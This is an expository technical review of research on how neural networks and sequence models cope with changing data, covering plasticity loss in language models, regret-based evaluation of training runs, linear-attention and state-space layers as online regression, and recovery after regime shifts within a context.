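Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained small networks on long series of tasks and varied only how abruptly each task replaced the last. One method of making the change gradual, task sampling, mixes the old and new datasets and raises the share of the new one in steps. In one series, each task assigned new random labels to images of handwritten digits. In another, a language model with a single Transformer block had to learn a new cipher for each task.

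With abrupt changes, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks on the digits and 12 on the cipher. Changing half of the task at a time helped somewhat. When each step changed only 2 per cent of the task, performance stayed nearly perfect. Steps of 2 per cent create 49 intermediate tasks between each pair of original tasks, so the abrupt and gradual versions need the same total amount of training for a fair comparison.

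This is the opposite of the ranking in convex theory, where the upper bound on total loss is often smaller for a few jumps than for gradual drift of the same total size. In the convex setting, a learner can start a fresh copy after a jump, adding only a fixed loss L. A single network has to continue training from its old weights, and after a jump, gradient descent from those weights may reach only a poor solution.

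Liu and Mou prove that a network can follow a gradual change if each step moves the loss function only slightly. The weights then stay in the valley around the old solution and reach the new one nearby. The proof treats each step as a linear distortion of the weights x, which changes the loss from f(x) to f(Wx), with W close to the identity matrix. This leaves the minimum loss unchanged. In effect, the theorem assumes that an equally good solution to the new task always lies close to the old one, and that training has time to reach it.

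### Loss of plasticity

Researchers have known for more than twenty years that long training can reduce a network's ability to learn from new data, an effect they call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which the network loses what it has already learned. Most earlier experiments used small networks or artificial tasks.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens per language, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and summed its validation loss during that training. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never trained on Vietnamese.

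This sum is close to a measurement of the segment cost L for a new source. It fell at first in the larger models, because knowledge of other languages helped with Vietnamese, and later rose in all of them. In the models with 5 and 12 million parameters, the rise began right after the first cycle. In the 83-million model, it began after the seventh. The researchers fitted the onset, counted in blocks of 5 billion tokens, as

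1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long. Extending the fit to a billion parameters gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That agrees roughly with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. But the extrapolation goes to more than three times the largest model in the fit, and two of the eight sizes lie some way from the line.

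Models can lose plasticity even without abrupt changes in their data. The three smallest models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose for this test did so when trained on a fixed mixture of all eight languages. In the largest of these three, with 27 million parameters, results on Vietnamese became worse than at the first test after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on the languages in turn. Shuffling the data may therefore delay the loss of plasticity without preventing it. The researchers found larger weights and more inactive units in many of the networks, but neither change reliably matched the timing of the loss.

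The measured effects are small. The 314-million model improved by a little over 1.5 per cent. A small percentage can still matter, because much of the total loss on any language is unavoidable. If the average loss were 3 and only 0.3 of it were avoidable, a 1 per cent rise in the total would be a 10 per cent rise in the avoidable part. But the baseline is the same model after one cycle, not an untrained one, so the results don't suggest that starting from scratch would be better.

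### How to judge a training run

The following procedure applies these measures to a run on data from several periods.

1. Record the loss on every batch before the model trains on it, and plot it by data period. If the run repeats data, use only the first pass.
2. Keep some data from each period out of training, and test saved models on all periods.
3. Train one model on each period alone and one on all periods shuffled together, with the same architecture. Measure their losses on held-out data.
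4. For each period, subtract the loss of the model trained on that period alone from the run's loss, and multiply by the number of steps. This estimates the regret on that interval.
5. Repeat the calculation on shorter intervals wherever the regret is high.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each period has 1,000 steps, and the losses are averages per token.

| Period | Run, before each update | Trained on this period alone | Trained on all periods, shuffled | Regret on the period | Final model of the run |
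|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 2.85 | 2.92 | 50 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 2.84 | 2.91 | 40 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.96 | 200 | 2.93 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 2.86 | 2.95 | 50 | 2.87 |

The run's static regret against the single shuffled model is only 10 over all 4,000 steps, but its switching regret, summed over the separate periods, is 340, mostly from period 3. Its adaptive regret is at least about 200, and could be higher if the worst interval doesn't match one of the periods.

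Measuring regret over shorter intervals shows what kind of problem the model has. If the excess loss in the four quarters of period 3 is 0.60, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, three-quarters of the regret comes from the first 250 steps, and the model recovered quickly from an abrupt shift. If the excess is 0.20 in every quarter, the model is either lagging behind a drifting source or learning too slowly.

A researcher can test for loss of plasticity by taking a saved model from the end of period 1 and training it on period 3, with the same learning rates and number of steps as the main run used there. If it ends with a lower loss than the main run did, training on period 2 has probably made the network slower to learn. The learning rates have to match because a schedule that lowers them over time also slows learning, even in a network that has lost no plasticity.

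A low or negative regret can also mean that the comparator is weak. A model trained from scratch on one short period may have too little data to learn the language well. In that case, it helps to start each comparator from the same pretrained model, and to repeat a few runs with different random seeds to see how large a difference arises by chance.

The last column shows forgetting, which regret does not measure. The final model's loss on period 1 is 3.05, compared with 2.90 when those data first appeared in the run and 2.85 for a model trained on them alone. This matters only if someone still needs the model to predict text from period 1. In that case, replay is the first remedy to try, and the loss on period 4 will show how much replay worsens predictions there.

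## Sequence models that adapt within their context

A trained sequence model can adapt to a new source without changing its weights, because its predictions also depend on its context, the data it has read so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. A transformer stores earlier tokens and accesses them through attention, while a recurrent or state-space layer compresses them into a fixed-size state. In both cases, recovery from a change of source depends on how quickly old data lose their influence.

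### Recurrent layers as online regression

A linear-attention layer turns each token into a key vector k_t, a value vector v_t and a query vector q_t. Its state is a matrix S_t, and its output is S_t q_t. The state therefore acts as the weights of a linear model that predicts values from keys, and each new pair (k_t, v_t) is a training example for that model.

The simplest layer just adds up the pairs: S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) derives this rule as one gradient step on the loss −⟨S k_t, v_t⟩, which keeps falling as the state grows. If the loss is instead half the squared error, ½‖S k_t − v_t‖², one gradient step gives the delta rule:

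S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1} k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ.

This is online gradient descent with step size β_t, which the layer computes from the current token. A design called DeltaNet uses this rule. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a gate α_t between 0 and 1:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

The cosine example fits this form. If the key is one observation and the value is the sum of its two neighbours, the right state is the single number 2cos(ω).

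### The decay gate as a discount

To see what the gate does, fix it at λ and leave out the delta rule's correction:

S_t = λS_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ = Σ_{i=1..t} λ^(t−i) v_i k_iᵀ.

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) write out this sum in *Learning to Adapt*, where the gate discounts old pairs by a factor of λ per step. With λ = 0.99, the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the effective window is about 100 tokens. Because the weights fall off gradually, the last 100 tokens carry only 63 per cent of the total.

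Suppose the cosine's coefficient drops from 1 to 0 after a long run. Least squares with a discount of 0.99 then estimates the coefficient as about 0.99^k after k new steps. The estimate gets halfway to 0 in 69 steps and nine-tenths of the way in 230. With equal weights, getting halfway took 1,000 steps in the earlier example.

*Test-time regression* (2025) derives gated linear attention and state-space layers such as Mamba-2 from least squares with geometrically decaying weights, but calls them suboptimal solutions. These layers omit the correction for the size and overlap of the keys. For example, if the same key-value pair arrives twice, plain linear attention doubles its prediction for that key, while least squares keeps it the same.

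Decay also adds loss when the source is constant. Suppose every key and value is 1, and Gated DeltaNet uses α = 0.99 and β = 0.1. Its state settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.9), or about 0.917, so its loss is about 0.007 at every step. If the value changes, the state closes nine-tenths of the gap to its new settling point within 20 steps. Most of this speed comes from the delta rule, which corrects the prediction for the key that keeps arriving. If a key doesn't return or overlap with later keys, only the gate erases its old value.

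### Designs beyond one gradient step

*Variational Linear Attention* (2026) argues that a single gate forgets everything at the same rate, so it can't erase an association that the layer has recently overwritten while preserving an older one that still holds. The paper replaces the gate with a matrix from recursive least squares, a method that updates the exact regression solution after each example. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) uses recursive least squares as a reference solver.

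Longhorn (2024) picks the new state by balancing its distance from the old state against its error on the latest pair. *MDN* (2026), which adds momentum to the delta rule, explains that Longhorn's adaptive step size comes from solving this problem exactly. MesaNet (2025) solves a regression on the context at test time with conjugate gradient, an iterative method for linear equations. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) also fits the whole past, giving older data less weight, and contrasts this with Gated DeltaNet, which has access to the past only through its compressed state. In test-time training layers and in Titans, the state can be a small neural network that takes gradient steps as the context arrives.

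*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) surveys designs that use the delta rule, a forget gate or both, including Gated DeltaNet and the newer Kimi Delta Attention.

### What the regret bounds cover

A layer doesn't automatically have a regret bound because its update has the form of an online learner. Theorems for gradient descent cover the delta rule if keys and values are bounded and the step sizes β_t follow a permitted schedule, but a trained layer computes β_t from the tokens and may not follow one. The logarithmic bound for least squares applies to MesaNet's regression only if the layer solves it exactly and weights all key-value pairs equally. If the state is a neural network with nonlinear layers, as it can be in Titans and test-time training layers, the loss is not convex in the state and these theorems don't apply.

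Even when a theorem applies, it bounds only the state's error in mapping keys to values. The model's prediction also depends on how the trained weights form those keys and values, and on any later layers. The regression form therefore explains why these designs can adapt, but it doesn't bound their prediction loss after a change.

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove bounds on prediction regret, but for a source that never changes. In their basic task, the label is a fixed linear function of the input plus noise, and they measure regret against the Bayes predictor, which has the lowest possible expected loss. They show that every layer that weights past examples only by age has regret of at least order √T, and that a state-space layer with exponential decay achieves the best possible constant.

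The √T comes from a trade-off. A window of length W adds a start-up loss proportional to W and a loss from noise proportional to T/W. Their sum is smallest when W is about √T, so the best window for 10,000 steps is about 100, or a decay of about 0.99. The Bayes predictor avoids the trade-off by using all the data at every step. The theorem describes the best weights in each class, which training may not find.

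In *Spectral State Space Models*, Agarwal, Suo and colleagues (2023) build a neural layer from the fixed filters of spectral filtering. They prove that, with suitable weights, the layer approximates any one linear system with a symmetric matrix of norm at most 1. This guarantee covers what the layer can represent, not its regret. A single such layer computes a fixed linear function of its inputs, so it can't learn a new rule within the context without help from nonlinear parts of the network.

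### Steady error under drift

Qin and colleagues study gated linear attention when the source drifts at every step. Each label is a weighted sum of ten random inputs, y_i = ⟨w_i, x_i⟩, and the weights move according to

w_i = γw_{i−1} + e_i,

where e_i is random noise with variance 0.01 per weight. Under certain starting conditions, they prove that training a one-layer model reaches the lowest expected loss for its decay λ. Their approximations suggest that the best λ is below 1, and their experiments agree.

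The table gives the expected squared error for γ = 0.95. Qin and colleagues measured the errors of recursive least squares and of least mean squares, a simple gradient method. The other figures follow from the model's equations, for contexts of 100 examples.

| Predictor | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 1.03 |
| Linear attention without decay | 0.98 |
| Linear attention with λ = 0.9 | 0.67 |
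| Least mean squares, step size 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Recursive least squares, discount 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Kalman filter that knows γ and the noise | at most 0.53 |

The best decay is close to 0.9, which gives an effective window of about ten examples. The gated layer beats both classical methods, but the classical methods used the same settings for every rate of drift. A discount of 0.98 gives a window of about 50 examples, which is probably too long here.

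The Kalman filter is optimal for this source. Each noiseless label removes, on average, at least a tenth of the remaining uncertainty about the ten weights. The next drift step multiplies what is left by 0.95² and adds 0.1. The filter's steady error E therefore satisfies E ≤ 0.95² · 0.9 · E + 0.1, so E is at most about 0.53. The one-layer model's error is at least a quarter higher than the filter's. Adding layers reduced the error in the experiments, and Qin and colleagues suggest that different layers track drift at different speeds.

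### Recovery after an abrupt shift

Sequence models handle a change of hidden state within the context more easily than a change of source. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested a transformer on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state jumps at random between a few values. Within the training length of 20 steps, the entropy of the transformer's predictions differed from the exact Bayes value by 0.000075 bits on average. The rules for the jumps stayed fixed within each sequence, so the test covers tracking the hidden state x_t, not adapting to a new f or h.

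Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers on sequences whose source changes. In their regression task, each context has 30 examples, and the linear rule switches once, between examples 10 and 20. In a second task, the context is 40 consecutive states from a linear system whose dynamics switch between steps 15 and 25.

The best predictor for such data runs a separate regression for every possible switching time and averages their predictions, giving more weight to switching times that fit the data better. Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate this average for the regression task.

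1. Attention adds up the products of inputs and labels from the start to each position.
2. For each candidate switching time, the network subtracts the sum up to that time, which leaves only the newer examples.
3. It computes a regression and a probability for each candidate.
4. It averages the predictions.

The number of attention heads in this construction grows with the number of candidates. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. The trained transformers nevertheless closely tracked the Bayes average in both tasks. After the switch, their error spiked, and they needed several observations to recover. A version given the switching time one step after the switch immediately matched one given it in advance.

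When the model was given the time of the change in advance, its error matched that of a regression fitted only to the current source's data. It still had to learn the new rule, so recovery time includes both detecting the change and learning the new source.

Old data can also help. In one version of the regression task, the new weights were nearly the negative of the old ones, so a decay gate would have discarded useful information. The transformer given the switching time matched a Bayes predictor that reuses the old estimate with its sign reversed.

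The researchers also gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of policy changes in a test on infectious disease data from Thailand. This reduced error by about 25 per cent on the forecasts that the changes affected most. The largest gains were in forecasts made shortly before a change, so the gains mostly reflect anticipating the change rather than recovering from it faster.

### Why the changes seen in training matter

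Training minimises the average loss on the training sequences, so a large enough model comes to resemble the Bayes predictor for those sequences. If the source never changes during training, that predictor keeps using old data as evidence about the current source, even after the source changes.

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) shows this with transformers trained only on fixed sources. Each token encodes a pair of symbols, and each symbol follows its own Markov chain, so its next value depends only on its current one. In the test, both chains' transition probabilities changed after 256 tokens. The transformer's loss closely followed that of a Bayes predictor that assumes no change. At token 1,024, when a quarter of the context came from the old source, the transformer still lost 0.35 bits per token more than on an unchanged source.

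A model's loss can stay high when the observation map changes to one outside the training family. In another test, Feder and Urbanke took a model trained with one fixed labelling of 64 tokens and permuted the labels from the start of the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the model and the matching Bayes predictor each still lost about 2.3 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source. On a smaller task with 16 labels, eight-layer models trained on sequences that each had their own labelling brought the extra loss down to 0.04 bits.

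The range of switching times matters in the same way. In one version, the transformers of Dudley and colleagues received no signal about the switch, but they had learned from training that it falls between examples 10 and 20. A Bayes predictor with that prior assigns zero probability to a switch at example 25, so a transformer that imitates it would probably recover slowly from one.

Architecture also affects recovery. In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) trained a state-space model and a small GPT-2 transformer on linear systems that never switched. They then tested both on 50-step runs in which the dynamics and the observation map changed together halfway through. Both models adapted, but the state-space model recovered faster and reached a lower error with a fifth as many parameters. The paper presents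 these results as curves and doesn't give recovery times.

The Kalman filter had the lowest error on fixed systems. After the switch, its error stayed high because it kept using the old system's matrices. A fairer baseline would be a filter that received the new matrices or tested for a switch. The result therefore doesn't show that a neural model beats the optimal filter.

Tang and colleagues also prove that the effect of an old disturbance on the state-space model's loss eventually fades exponentially. Their bound on this effect is proportional to n⁵ρⁿ after n steps, where ρ is at least the rate at which the system forgets. With ρ = 0.95, the value for their test systems, the bound keeps rising for about 97 steps, so it can't explain a recovery within the 25 steps after the switch.

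### Physical systems that change between contexts

*LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) applies in-context learning to physical systems whose parameters vary, such as a pendulum whose length, damping and gravity differ in each test. The prompt contains example states, each paired with the state that followed it. One transformer predicts the next state, and a second learns a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall at every step if the system is stable. If a predicted state breaks this condition, the method shrinks the prediction towards zero until the condition holds.

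Jena and colleagues compared LILAD with ordinary in-context learning and with MAML, which adjusts a network's weights by gradient steps on the prompt. The table shows each model's mean absolute error when it continued the sequence from its own predictions.

| System | LILAD | Ordinary in-context learning | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Double pendulum | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
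| Five linked microgrids | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Epidemic in two populations | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Heat on a grid of 100 points | 0.060 | 6.354 | not tested |

Each figure averages 20 trajectories. For the pendulum, the errors of ordinary in-context learning varied so much that their standard error, about 0.015, is as large as the gap between its average error and LILAD's. The heat result is much clearer. Ordinary in-context learning sometimes diverged there, and LILAD's stability condition prevents such divergence.

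These results don't measure recovery from a change within the context, because every prompt comes from one fixed system. The researchers also shuffled the pairs, so if a prompt mixed data from two pendulum arms, the model couldn't tell from their order which arm was current. The stability condition requires every system to settle at zero, which rules out a frictionless pendulum.

### A test that separates the kind of change from its size and timing

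A model may recover faster from one kind of change only because that change was smaller or came at a more familiar time. The following test uses the cosine with a little noise and separates the effect of the kind of change from the effects of its size and timing.

1. Choose two kinds of change: a new frequency, which alters f, and a constant added to every reading, which alters h.
2. Match their sizes by the loss that the old rule adds per step once its memory holds only new data. If the old coefficient is 1 and the amplitude is 1, a new coefficient of 0.8 and an added constant of 0.14 each add about 0.02.
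3. Draw the time of the change from the same range for both kinds. Make an abrupt version and a gradual one that takes 100 steps around the same midpoint.
4. Train one copy of the model without changes, one on each kind and version, and one on all of them. Test every copy on every combination, with some sizes and times outside the training range.
5. Include runs with no change and runs with only a shove, to see whether the model discards good data unnecessarily.
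6. Compare each copy with the Bayes predictor for its own training data and with a predictor that knows when the change happens.

The loss alone may not show why a model fails. Regressing the model's predictions on the last two observations, over a short stretch, estimates the coefficient it is using. If the frequency changes after 200 steps, a model that has adapted has a coefficient near 0.8, while one that ignores the new rule keeps a coefficient near 1 and adds 0.02 to the loss at every step. A model that averages the old and new rules, weighted by the amount of data from each, has a coefficient of about 0.9 after another 200 steps and adds 0.005 per step.

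Each sequence needs its own estimate, because averaging can hide abrupt switches between rules. If the model switches after a different delay in each sequence, the average over thousands of sequences changes smoothly, as if the model were mixing the rules.

Reversing the sign of the regression weights makes the difference easier to see. A model that keeps the old rule then has four times the squared error of always predicting zero. A model that averages the two rules equally predicts zero, so it matches that baseline, while one that has adapted has an error near zero. The model must not have been trained on such reversals, because it could then learn to flip the sign of the old rule without learning the new one from fresh data.
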